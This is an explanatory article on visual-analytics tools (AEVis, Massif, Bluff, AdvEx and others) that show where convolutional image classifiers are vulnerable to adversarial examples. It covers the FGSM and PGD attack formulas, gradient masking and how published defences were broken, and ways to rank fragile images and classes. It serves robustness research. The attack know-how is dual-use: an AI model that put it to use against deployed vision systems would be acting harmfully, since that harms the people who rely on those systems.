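# Using visual analytics to find where a neural network is vulnerable to adversarial examples

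## Adversarial examples and what visual-analytics tools show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known examples are images. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that leading neural networks misread pictures that hardly differ from ones they classify correctly. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a network labelled it a gibbon with high confidence, although the two photographs look the same to a person. Physical objects can also fool these models. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a specially made sticker on a hat that fooled a public face-recognition system.

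Since about 2018, several research groups have built visual-analytics tools for studying adversarial attacks. These tools combine computed measures with interactive visualizations so that a person can find the images, classes and internal parts of a network through which an attack works.

### What the attacker may do

Take a classifier $f$ that returns one probability per class, and an image $x$ with true label $y$ that the classifier gets right. In the definition that Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, work with, the altered image $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example when

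$$\arg\max_i f(x+\delta)_i \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, and it would still count as an adversarial example.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. Two norms are common in this literature. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which limits the overall change but lets the attacker distribute it freely. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) uses budgets of up to 0.03 for an $L_\infty$ attack and up to 0.5 for an $L_2$ attack, both on CIFAR-10, a standard set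 of small photographs in ten classes. Although 0.5 is the larger number, it allows less change when the change is spread across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 0.03 gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.66. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a change of roughly 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps per value if spread evenly, or 127 steps if concentrated on one value.

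Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack does without them, and two methods are common. ZOO, one of the attacks that You and her co-authors demonstrate, changes the input and estimates the gradient from the resulting changes in the confidence scores. The other method is transfer, in which the attacker builds the images against known networks in the hope that they also fool the target. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work by Cao and colleagues, tested both kinds of access. A white-box attack reduced a ResNet-101's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.9%, while transferred images reduced the accuracy of a VGG-16, an older design, from 84.8% to 22.4%. Because the networks themselves differ, the gap between these results can't be attributed to the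 attacker's access alone.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label $t$. Das, Park and colleagues (2020) write this in *Bluff* as $f(x+\delta)=t$ with $t \neq y$. Targeted attacks suit an analyst who wants to compare two classes, such as pandas and armadillos, because every successful attack makes the model label an image of one class as the other. With an untargeted attack, the analyst can also learn about the model from the wrong labels that result.

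### Two attacks, step by step

Both of the standard white-box attacks turn training upside down. Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

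The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value rises. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate and moves every value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the strongest possible attack under an $L_\infty$ budget, and the loss would rise by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Changes too small to see can therefore do a lot of damage, because their effects add up across all the values. For example, if each of the 3,072 values had a gradient of size 0.01, an attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ would raise the loss by about 0.96.

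Real networks are not straight lines, so the gradient at the original image goes stale as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The clip operation keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and within the valid colour range. The $L_2$ version steps along the gradient itself and scales down the whole perturbation when its $L_2$ norm exceeds the limit. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the wrong label $t$ and subtracts the step, to make the model predict $t$.

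Li and colleagues use a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps, on a colour scale from 0 to 255. With these settings, if a colour value starts at 100 and its gradient is positive, FGSM moves it to 108 in one step. PGD moves it to 102 on the first step and, if the gradient stays positive, to 108 by the fourth. The fifth step would take it to 110, but clipping returns it to 108. By the sixth step, the other 3,071 values have also changed, and the gradient for this value may have turned negative, in which case PGD lowers it to 106. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. Both attacks depend on useful gradients, and some models mask their gradients without being more robust.

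These are all evasion attacks, which target a finished model. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich, 2021) distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In 2019, Ma and colleagues built a visual-analytics tool for analyzing poisoning attacks, which surveys often list beside the tools described below. It shows how tampered training examples shift a classifier's decisions, and this calls for different evidence than analyzing evasion does.

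### Channels, activations and logits

Nearly all the tools examine convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, small grids of learned weights that slide over the layer's input and measure how well each spot matches a pattern. Each filter outputs a grid of numbers called a channel, and each number is an activation. Filters near the input respond to lines and colours, and later ones to parts of objects, such as a cat's head or a car's wheel.

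In the network that Li and colleagues use as their illustration, the last convolutional layer produces 512 channels of 14 × 14 activations each. A pooling layer reduces every grid to a single number $a_k$. A final linear layer then computes, for each class $c$, a weighted sum

$$z_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k + b_c ,$$

where $w_{ck}$ is the amount by which channel $k$ counts for or against the class and $b_c$ is a constant. The result $z_c$ is the class's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With only two classes, logits of 5 for cat and 3 for dog give cat a probability of 88%; exchange the two and it falls to 12%. Since the weights are out of the attacker's reach, the only way to bring about such an exchange is through the activations. And a large change in a channel that carries almost no weight for either class will do very little.

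*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) may be the most direct evidence that adversarial errors usually arise before the final layer. It describes a method that uses a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text together, to sort a classifier's errors into encoder errors, which arise where the network turns the image into features, and head errors, which arise where it turns the features into a label. PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 reduced a ResNet18 to 0% accuracy, and the method assigned 93.27% of the errors to the encoder. This result covers only one network and one attack, and the split depends on the sorting method, but it gives a reason to look at channels.

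The papers use "neuron" in different senses. Li and colleagues use it interchangeably with "filter", and Das and colleagues say that their neurons are also called channels or features. Liu and colleagues use "neuron" for one position in a grid of activations and call the whole grid a "feature map". So "neuron 403" in one paper is a whole grid, while the "millions of neurons" in another are single entries. From here on, "channel", the least ambiguous of these words, means the whole grid, whatever term a paper uses.

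### Why a list of failures was not enough

In *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Chatzimparmpas (2025) describes visual analytics as combining computational analysis with interactive visualisation, with the analyst contributing knowledge that the computation lacks. In practice, the interaction depends on linked views. When the analyst clicks on a group of images in one panel, the other panels update to show those images, their labels and the channels they activate.

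Visual-analytics tools can add detail to the results of an attack. An attack already yields a list of the images that failed and the robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet18 classified 8,200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and PGD caused it to misclassify all of them. The robust accuracy was therefore zero, and the list of failures included every image. Neither result shows that the network classified a large share of the cat pictures as dogs after the attack, or what it was responding to when it did.

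Liu and colleagues, who presented the tool AEVis in 2018, worked with the team that had won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. The team was very good at making networks fail but said that explaining the failures was slow. Its members would pick out the most strongly activated neurons and try to work out their roles, which misled them whenever a picture contained a second conspicuous object. In a photograph of a sheepdog, for example, the most active channel detected a ball.

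Choosing where to look was a separate difficulty. One expert started from a layer he knew from experience to be important, but this failed with every new architecture, and he had to go through layer after layer. The other wanted to know whether an attacked image diverges from the original at some critical layer or the difference accumulates gradually through the network, which a list of errors could not show.

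These views come from two people on one team who helped design the tool. But You and colleagues got similar answers when they interviewed three teachers and three learners of the subject. One teacher said that comparing the images shows what changed but not why the model errs. Another wanted to see the effect on the whole dataset as well as on single images.

### Weak inputs, weak classes, weak channels

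"Where is the network vulnerable?" can mean several things, and the tools differ in which one they take on.

A network's vulnerability can depend on the input. A tiny perturbation changes the prediction for some images but not others, and some regions within an image matter more than others. *RobustMap* (Li and Kuang, 2025) looks beyond the test set. It trains a generative model on the test samples and maps the network's robustness across the new samples that model can generate. A second network predicts the robustness so that the map appears quickly. *DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022) covers networks that locate objects as well as naming them, and highlights the image regions that contribute to an attack's success. Its code repository (poloclub, 2022) lists Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector.

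Analysts can also look for vulnerability by class. Networks under attack tend to make particular errors, such as mistaking cats for dogs, and an analyst who knows these errors can see which classes are worth comparing.

Asking where a network is vulnerable can also mean asking which channels are vulnerable. When Liu and colleagues examined an image of a panda that their network took for a monkey, they found that a channel that normally responds to the black patch of a panda's ear had not responded. Researchers disagree on what makes such a channel vulnerable. *Massif* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) rates a channel as more vulnerable if even a weak attack greatly changes its activation. Li and colleagues instead rank channels by measures tied to the image regions under attack and to the final prediction. Both methods identify channels that are strongly affected by the chosen measure, but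 a high ranking alone does not show that a channel causes the error.

| Tool | Network | Attack | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEVis, 2018: Liu and colleagues | ResNet-101, VGG-16 | Untargeted; white-box and transferred | Channels |
| AEVis, 2020: Cao and colleagues | ResNet-101 | Untargeted FGSM, repeated with momentum | Channels |
| Massif, 2020: Das and colleagues | InceptionV1 | Targeted fast gradient method | Channels |
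| Bluff, 2020: Das and colleagues | InceptionV1 | Targeted PGD, $L_2$, ε up to 0.5 | Channels |
| Activation profiles, 2021: Cantareira and colleagues | Convolutional image classifiers | White-box evasion | Layers, then channels |
| DetectorDetective, 2022: Vellaichamy and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Adversarial images for object detectors | Inputs |
| Neuron vulnerability, 2023: Li and colleagues | ResNet18, wide ResNet18 | PGD, $L_\infty$, ε = 8/255 | Inputs, classes, channels |
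| AdvEx, 2023: You and colleagues | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-34 | FGSM and ZOO | Inputs, classes |
| RobustMap, 2025: Li and Kuang | Deep neural networks in general | Predicted robustness of generated samples | Inputs |

"Momentum" in the second row means that each step keeps some of the direction of the previous steps. The table omits *VisMoDAl* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) because it applies visual analytics to vision-language models given corrupted images, where no adversary chooses the change.

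The attacks in the table vary too much to compare the tools' findings directly. Massif's worked example uses a maximum strength of 3.5 and Bluff's scale ends at 0.5, but neither is comparable to the 8/255 in the row for Li and colleagues. The designers also disagree about where in the network to look. Both versions of AEVis trace critical channels through many layers, but Cantareira and colleagues object that the tool gives too little guidance on which layer to examine. Li and colleagues consider such tracing intricate and partly random, and examine only the last convolutional layer, where each channel feeds almost directly into the logits. Their approach therefore can't show how the disturbance built up in earlier layers.

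A different criticism of AEVis and Bluff, made by You and colleagues, is that each tool examines one model at a time, so an analyst cannot tell whether a weakness comes from the architecture, the training or the task. AdvEx compares two networks side by side, such as a ResNet-34 trained in the ordinary way and another trained with TRADES, which builds resistance to attack into the training objective. The user can raise the perturbation budget and see how the two networks diverge, but AdvEx does not examine their channels to show why.

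## Preparing the attacked images

Every tool described here starts from pairs of images, each an original and its attacked counterpart. Before drawing any view, the analyst must choose an attack, a norm, a budget, a number of steps and restarts, and a goal, and then decide which pairs to keep. These choices affect which weak points the views can reveal.

### Two published set-ups

Li and colleagues ran the PGD attack described above, with its budget of 8/255, on two datasets. It fooled the network every time on CIFAR-10, but less often on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. A wide ResNet18 classified just over half of the 36,500 Places365 validation images correctly, and PGD fooled it on 12,298 of the correctly classified images. The paper gives the number of correctly classified images as both 19,745 and 19,475, so the success rate was either 62% or 63%.

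For AEVis, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 contest and used the winning team's method to make one untargeted adversarial example from each. These examples reduced ResNet-101's accuracy to almost zero, but reduced VGG-16's accuracy less when transferred to it.

Transferred images can also produce a weaker error inside the network. VGG-16 misclassified an attacked panda image as a beagle with a score of only 0.46, while real beagles scored 0.75 to 1.0. The expert using AEVis found no clear layer where the panda began to resemble the beagles. A white-box attack is therefore better for producing a pronounced error to trace, while transfer is better for studying what an attacker without the weights could do.

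### Choosing the attack, norm and budget

Most analysts should start with an iterative white-box attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that the choice of optimiser matters far less than using many steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns against relying on default settings alone, because researchers tuned them on earlier models and they may work badly on a new one.

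The analyst also has to decide what the attack should optimise. PGD solves the problem on the left below, and a minimum-distance attack solves the one on the right:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\qquad \min \|\delta\| \;\;\text{such that}\;\; \arg\max_i f(x+\delta)_i \neq y .$$

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its images often end up deep inside the wrong class, and the changes in activation are large and easy to see. A minimum-distance attack stops just past the boundary, so its images show smaller changes in activation, but it also gives the size of the smallest change to each image found to fool the network. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports the median of these sizes for $L_2$ attacks.

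The norm should fit the task. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, for instance, Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting how many features change. They concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but expect a model that fails under them to fail under more realistic attacks too. However, Athalye and colleagues note that training on $L_\infty$ adversarial examples gives only limited protection under other norms.

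Many CIFAR-10 experiments use a budget of 8/255, but this can be too large for studying an undefended network. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) used $L_\infty$ PGD to attack two VGG-16 networks, one trained normally and one trained partly on adversarial examples, and measured how much the activations in the last convolutional layer changed relative to their original size.

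| Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarially trained | Relative change, ordinary | Relative change, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 20.6% | 72.2% | 1.48 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 2.5% | 57.5% | 1.75 | 0.42 |
| 6/255 | 0.6% | 44.9% | 1.83 | 0.56 |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 37.2% | 1.88 | 0.66 |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the ordinary network gets one image in a thousand right, so there are almost no correct classifications to compare the failures with. At 2/255 it still gets about a fifth right. Going from 2/255 to 8/255 also increases the relative internal change by 27% in the ordinary network but nearly triples it in the other. An analyst comparing two networks should therefore use several budgets.

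### Steps, restarts and targets

Li and colleagues ran PGD for seven steps of 2/255, which left few steps to correct the perturbation after it reached the budget. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps, running each attack until it stopped improving. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' attack already succeeded on every image, but more steps could have changed the attacked images and therefore the activations. On Places365, the attack failed on over 7,000 images, a surprisingly high number for an undefended network at this budget, and more steps might also have made it succeed on some of them.

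A restart repeats the attack from another random point within the budget, in case the previous run got stuck. *MemLoss* (2025) uses 40 steps and five restarts at 8/255 for one of its tests. It also describes a simple way to check the attack, by adding more and more steps and restarts and watching the robust accuracy. If the accuracy barely falls, as happened there, this kind of attack is probably about as strong as it can get.

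Whether to set a target depends partly on the classes. ImageNet is a large photo collection with many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may succeed by making a network classify a German shepherd as a Doberman, and an analyst learns little from that. Athalye and colleagues therefore picked target classes at random for ImageNet. Targeted attacks are harder, so a failed one is weak evidence that the network is robust.

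The target class can also influence which channels an attack affects most. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks towards ten target classes and listed the most affected channels for each. The lists were similar in the early layers but differed a lot in the late ones. An analyst who uses only one target and looks only at the last convolutional layer may therefore mistake channels specific to that target for general weak points.

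### Which images to keep

Li and colleagues keep an image only if the network classified it correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. The first condition makes sense because it excludes errors the attack didn't cause. The second gives the analyst a clear before-and-after contrast, but it also removes every image on which the attack failed.

Discarding the images that resisted the attack creates a selection effect. Suppose a channel changes sharply in 90% of the fooled images. If it also changes sharply in 90% of the resisting images, the change does not explain why some images failed and others did not. An analyst can't make this comparison without the resisting images. Li and colleagues had thousands of them for Places365 but none for CIFAR-10, where a smaller attack budget might have left some.

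The analyst often narrows the set further while exploring it. Li and colleagues could not fit 365 classes on the screen, so they chose the ten with the most misclassified images and then the ten most common wrong labels within those. They then picked individual images with especially large drops in probability. In the AEVis panda case, the expert was studying one panda image and added ten more that the network had also mistaken for guenon monkeys. Such extreme or uniform cases are easier to interpret, but they don't show how common a pattern is.

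Even a random choice of images affects the results. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports an experiment in which adversarial images were made with PGD on one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and then tested on a larger one. Across 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each, the success rate ranged from 61.7% to 74.0%. It averaged 52.6% for samples from the tenth of the images that were hardest to attack and 86.0% for samples from the most fragile tenth. If an analyst uses different images for two networks, a difference of a few percentage points between them may therefore come from the images.

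### How gradient masking makes a model look robust

An image may also survive because the attack received a useless gradient, a problem called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist near the image, but the network's gradients do not lead the attack to them.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, give an unusually clear example. They trained networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled bubble, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.218 for "mark" and −48.582 for "blank". The attack then failed as follows:

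1. After softmax, the probability of "blank" should be about $e^{-97.8}$, or $3 \times 10^{-43}$.
2. That is too small for the computer's 32-bit arithmetic to represent properly, and it becomes zero. The probabilities $p$ are now exactly $[1, 0]$.
3. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $y$ is the true label written as $[1, 0]$. The result is $[0, 0]$.
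4. Backpropagation multiplies this zero through every earlier layer, so the gradient is zero at every pixel.
5. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change the image and the attack fails.

A similar bubble with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 did not cause this problem because its probability of "blank" was about $10^{-16}$, not zero, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

Mahmood and colleagues fixed the attack by replacing the loss with a difference between logits, $\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$. This loss skips softmax, so it still has a usable gradient when the network is extremely confident. On a ResNet-20 trained with both clear and ambiguous marks, robust accuracy under the usual loss was 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, while under the new loss it was zero at both budgets.

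These networks, like most that analysts study with visual tools, had no defence against attacks. Masking can also combine with the selection effect. If an analyst discards every failed attack, the images with zero gradients disappear from the views, so the network's most confident predictions may be missing without anyone noticing.

Defences can mask gradients in other ways. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Some used operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. They adapted their attacks to each problem and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. For example, when a defence included a non-differentiable step, they ran the network normally but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when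 computing the gradient. When a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. Most follow from the fact that an attacker with more freedom or information should never do worse. The first three are a one-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, and a larger budget failing to raise the success rate. The fourth is an unlimited attack that sometimes fails, since it can replace the whole image and should always succeed. The fifth is random guessing within the budget that finds adversarial examples a gradient attack misses. Under the usual loss, the ballot network showed two of these signs. Its robust accuracy rose with the budget and was still 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker can set every pixel freely.

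Passing all five checks does not prove that the gradients are useful. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, present a counterexample. Analysts can also test the gradient more directly:

- **Compare it with measured changes in the loss.** *DRIFT* (2025) describes moving an image slightly forwards and backwards in random directions and checking whether the loss changes as the gradient predicts. The size of the gradient matters too. In the ballot example both the predicted and the measured change would be zero, so they would agree perfectly.
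- **Replace it with random noise.** In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on one defence did about as well with noise as with the real gradient, which suggests that the gradient contained little useful information.
- **Plot the loss around an image.** *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows a surface full of spikes, where gradient steps easily get stuck. Turning off the defence's randomness made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum.

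*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes several ways to measure it. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, no single test yet covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

### Would another attack give the same ranking?

One of the two experts who tried Li and colleagues' tool thought that another attack, such as FGSM, might change how vulnerable each channel appeared, but he guessed that the change would be small on the same network. Li and colleagues left comparing attacks for later.

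In *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) studied a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They copied a few first-layer channels from an attacked image into the network's processing of the original and measured how much the logits changed. They compared Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, with the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack and the black-box HopSkipJump attack. The rankings of three-channel combinations were mostly the same for all three attacks.

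The size of the effect, however, differed greatly between attacks. With Auto-PGD, copying certain sets of three of the 16 channels cut accuracy by over 90%, while the other attacks required copying almost all the channels to do comparable damage. One likely reason is that the other attacks look for small changes that barely cross the decision boundary, so copying only some of the channels is not enough to change the label. An analyst using only one attack could therefore identify much the same channels but badly misjudge how much harm a few of them can do.

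The result supports the expert's guess only for the first layer of one network. Coppola and Lee also found that channels whose filters had larger weights tended to be more vulnerable, and such filters would amplify a disturbance from any attack. Li and colleagues rank channels in the last convolutional layer, where Zhang and colleagues found that even the choice of target changes the list. Until someone runs the same test on that layer, it is safer to repeat a ranking with a second kind of attack.

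### What to record

Another analyst needs the following to repeat the views:

- the network's exact weights, its image preprocessing and its accuracy before the attack;
- the attack's name, software version and loss function, and the source network if the images were transferred;
- the norm, the budget and the colour scale, since 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1;
- the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the random seeds;
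- the goal of the attack and the rule for choosing targets;
- the number of images at the start, classified correctly, fooled and displayed, with the reason for each exclusion;
- the results of the masking checks;
- the attacked images themselves, including the failed attempts.

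## Finding the most vulnerable images and classes

The analyst has to choose which attacked images to inspect, because there can be too many to view one at a time. Li and colleagues had 8,200 pairs for CIFAR-10 alone. An overview helps the analyst pick two classes that the attack makes the network confuse, and then a few images from that group.

### From thousands of pairs to one

Li and colleagues' overview starts with two scatterplots, one of the original images and one of the attacked images. Each dot is an image, positioned by projecting the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer onto two dimensions, so images with similar numbers tend to land close together. The analyst can colour the dots by true label or by predicted label. When Li and colleagues coloured the attacked CIFAR-10 images by predicted label, they saw large clusters of a single colour. When they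 coloured them by true label, each cluster split into smaller patches. The images that the network now labelled as dogs included a large patch of cats.

A matrix beside the scatterplots has a row for each true class and a column for each class predicted after the attack. Darker cells hold more images. In the part of Places365 that Li and colleagues examined, the darkest cell held images of boxing rings that the network mistook for martial arts gyms. The matrix can also reveal the attacker's goal, since a targeted attack darkens a single column.

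The analyst can click a cell or draw a loop around some dots to see the image pairs, with bars for the predicted probabilities. The pairs can be sorted by the $L_2$ size of the perturbation or by how much the attack changed the probability of the true or the wrong label. Li and colleagues sorted the cats by perturbation size and chose the one with the smallest. They sorted the boxing rings by the drop in probability, and in the top pairs the network went from recognising a boxing ring to giving "martial arts gym" a probability of 100%.

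AdvEx, the tool by You and colleagues, adds the perturbation budget, ε, to this kind of overview. It shows a scatterplot for each of two networks. Each image is a circle, with its left half coloured by true label and its right half by current prediction. When the user sets a new ε with a slider and starts the attack, the circles move, some right halves change colour, and a bar showing robust accuracy rises or falls. If the user selects a group of images in one scatterplot, AdvEx highlights the same images in the other, which makes it easy to see whether a group that fails in one network also fails in the other.

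To keep large datasets readable, AdvEx divides the scatterplot into bins and draws only a sample of the images. The image it draws for a bin has the bin's most common prediction, so if an attack has changed the predictions for 40% of the images in a bin, the visible circle may look unaffected. Users should zoom in before concluding that the attack failed in a region.

### Why the usual sort orders miss fragile images

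An image is fragile if a very small perturbation changes its label. Attack success can't rank images by fragility when the attack succeeds on all of them, as it did on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' sort orders give each image a different number, but those numbers don't measure fragility.

The $L_2$ size looks like a distance to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted label changes. However, PGD doesn't stop at that boundary, and by its last step most colour values are at or near the limit. For a 32 × 32 colour image with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the size can be at most

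$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{3072} = \tfrac{8}{255}\times 55.4 \approx 1.74 .$$

An image that would have changed label at 1/255 and one that only just changed label at 8/255 can both have a perturbation size of about 1.7. The remaining differences in size mostly have causes other than vulnerability. A white pixel's colour values, for example, are already at their maximum, so they stay the same wherever the attack would raise them. If this happens to a quarter of the image's colour values and the rest reach the limit, the size falls to 1.51. Colour values whose gradient keeps changing sign also tend to stop short of the limit. The cat image with the smallest perturbation may therefore have a pale background rather than be especially vulnerable.

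Sorting by the drop in probability has a different bias, towards images that the network was sure about. An image that the network labelled "boxing ring" with a probability of 45% can lose at most 45 points, although it was probably close to the boundary already, while one that started at 100% can lose all 100. Sorting this way gives striking examples but doesn't show which images were easiest to attack.

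### Ranking by the smallest budget that works

A better measure is the smallest budget at which the label changes. Minimum-distance attacks look for this value directly. With PGD, the analyst can find it by bisection, which halves the range of possible values again and again:

1. Attack the image at the full budget, say 8/255. If the attack fails, record the image as "above 8/255" and keep it in the list.
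2. If the attack succeeds, the answer lies between 0 and 8/255. Attack again at the midpoint, 4/255.
3. If that attack succeeds, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. If it fails, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

This example uses invented numbers for three images that all fail at a budget of 8/255. Budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Image | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth | Smallest ε | $L_2$ size at 8 | Drop in probability at 8 |
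|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4: succeeds | 2: succeeds | 1: succeeds | 0.5: fails | 0.5 to 1 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| B | 4: succeeds | 2: fails | 3: succeeds | 2.5: fails | 2.5 to 3 | 1.51 | 0.93 |
| C | 4: fails | 6: succeeds | 5: fails | 5.5: fails | 5.5 to 6 | 1.68 | 0.99 |

Image A is by far the most fragile, but sorting by $L_2$ size would put B first, and sorting by the drop in probability would put C first and A last.

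The upper limit is certain, because the analyst has an adversarial example of that size. The lower limit is only a size at which the attack failed, so a weak attack or a masked gradient makes an image look more robust than it is. The attack's step size should shrink with the budget, for instance by staying at a quarter of the budget, as in Li and colleagues' settings. A step of 2/255 would overshoot a budget of 0.5/255 every time.

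Bisection takes a moderate amount of computation. Five attacks of 40 steps need 200 gradient computations per image, or about 1.6 million for all 8,200 CIFAR-10 images. An analyst who has already picked a cell of the matrix can run bisection on just the few hundred images in it. AdvEx's slider gives a rough estimate of the budget without extra computation. If a circle changes colour between the settings 0.01 and 0.02, the attack needs a budget between roughly 2.6/255 and 5.1/255. But AdvEx uses FGSM here, and a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller budget.

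Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ATVis*, rank images by distance as well. Their tool follows a network through adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, and it lists every image with its average distance to the boundary. To estimate that distance, they use an attack called FAB, which treats the nearby boundary as flat, moves straight towards it and repeats this until it crosses. For a flat boundary between the true class $y$ and another class $k$, the $L_\infty$ distance is

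$$\frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_k)\|_1},$$

the gap between the two logits divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This also explains why confidence is a poor guide to fragility. With a logit gap of 4, an image is 0.01 from the boundary if the gradient's absolute values add up to 400, and 0.04 from it if they add up to 100.

ATVis also has a measure that takes less computation, the number of PGD steps before the label changes. This count indicates how far an image is from the decision boundary only for the first few steps. If PGD starts at the original image and takes steps of 2/255, an image whose label changes at the first step must have a smallest ε of 2/255 or less. With a budget of 8/255, the perturbation can reach its limit by the fourth step. After that, a higher count shows only that the attack had to search longer.

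### Measuring which classes are weak

For a class $c$ with $n_c$ test images, the per-class robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{images of class } c \text{ still classified correctly at budget } \varepsilon}{n_c}.$$

The matrix adds information about where the errors go. If $N_{ck}$ is the number of images of class $c$ that the attack turns into class $k$, the share of successful attacks on $c$ that land in $k$ is

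$$T_{ck} = \frac{N_{ck}}{\sum_{j \neq c} N_{cj}} .$$

With ten classes, each of the nine wrong labels would receive about 11% of a class's errors if they were spread evenly. If 60% of the cat images that fool the network are labeled as dogs, the network has a specific problem with those two classes. The analyst should also check the opposite cell, for dogs labeled as cats, because the rate may differ. Adding up the errors in a column shows how often images from all the other classes are mistaken for that class.

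The shading can mislead if it shows raw counts. In this invented example, each class has 1,000 test images:

| Class | Correct before the attack | Fooled | Robust accuracy | Share of correct images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 700 | 490 | 21% | 70% |
| Automobile | 950 | 570 | 38% | 60% |

Cats are weaker on both measures, yet the automobile row contains more fooled images and looks darker. The effect is even stronger in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, where PGD fooled every image, so each row total equals the number of images in that class that the network classified correctly before the attack. The totals therefore reflect the network's accuracy on each class rather than how easy the class is to attack, and only the spread within each row is informative. An analyst can instead lower the budget or compare the median smallest ε of each class, which still differs between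 classes when every robust accuracy is zero.

Robust accuracy is harder to estimate precisely for classes with few images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a robust accuracy of 30% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Places365 has only 100 validation images per class, so the margin at the same accuracy is about 9 points, and many apparent differences between scene classes could be due to chance.

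### When there are more than ten classes

Li and colleagues limit Places365 to ten classes partly because people can't tell 365 colours apart. AdvEx, by You and colleagues, has a limit of 12 classes for the same reason.

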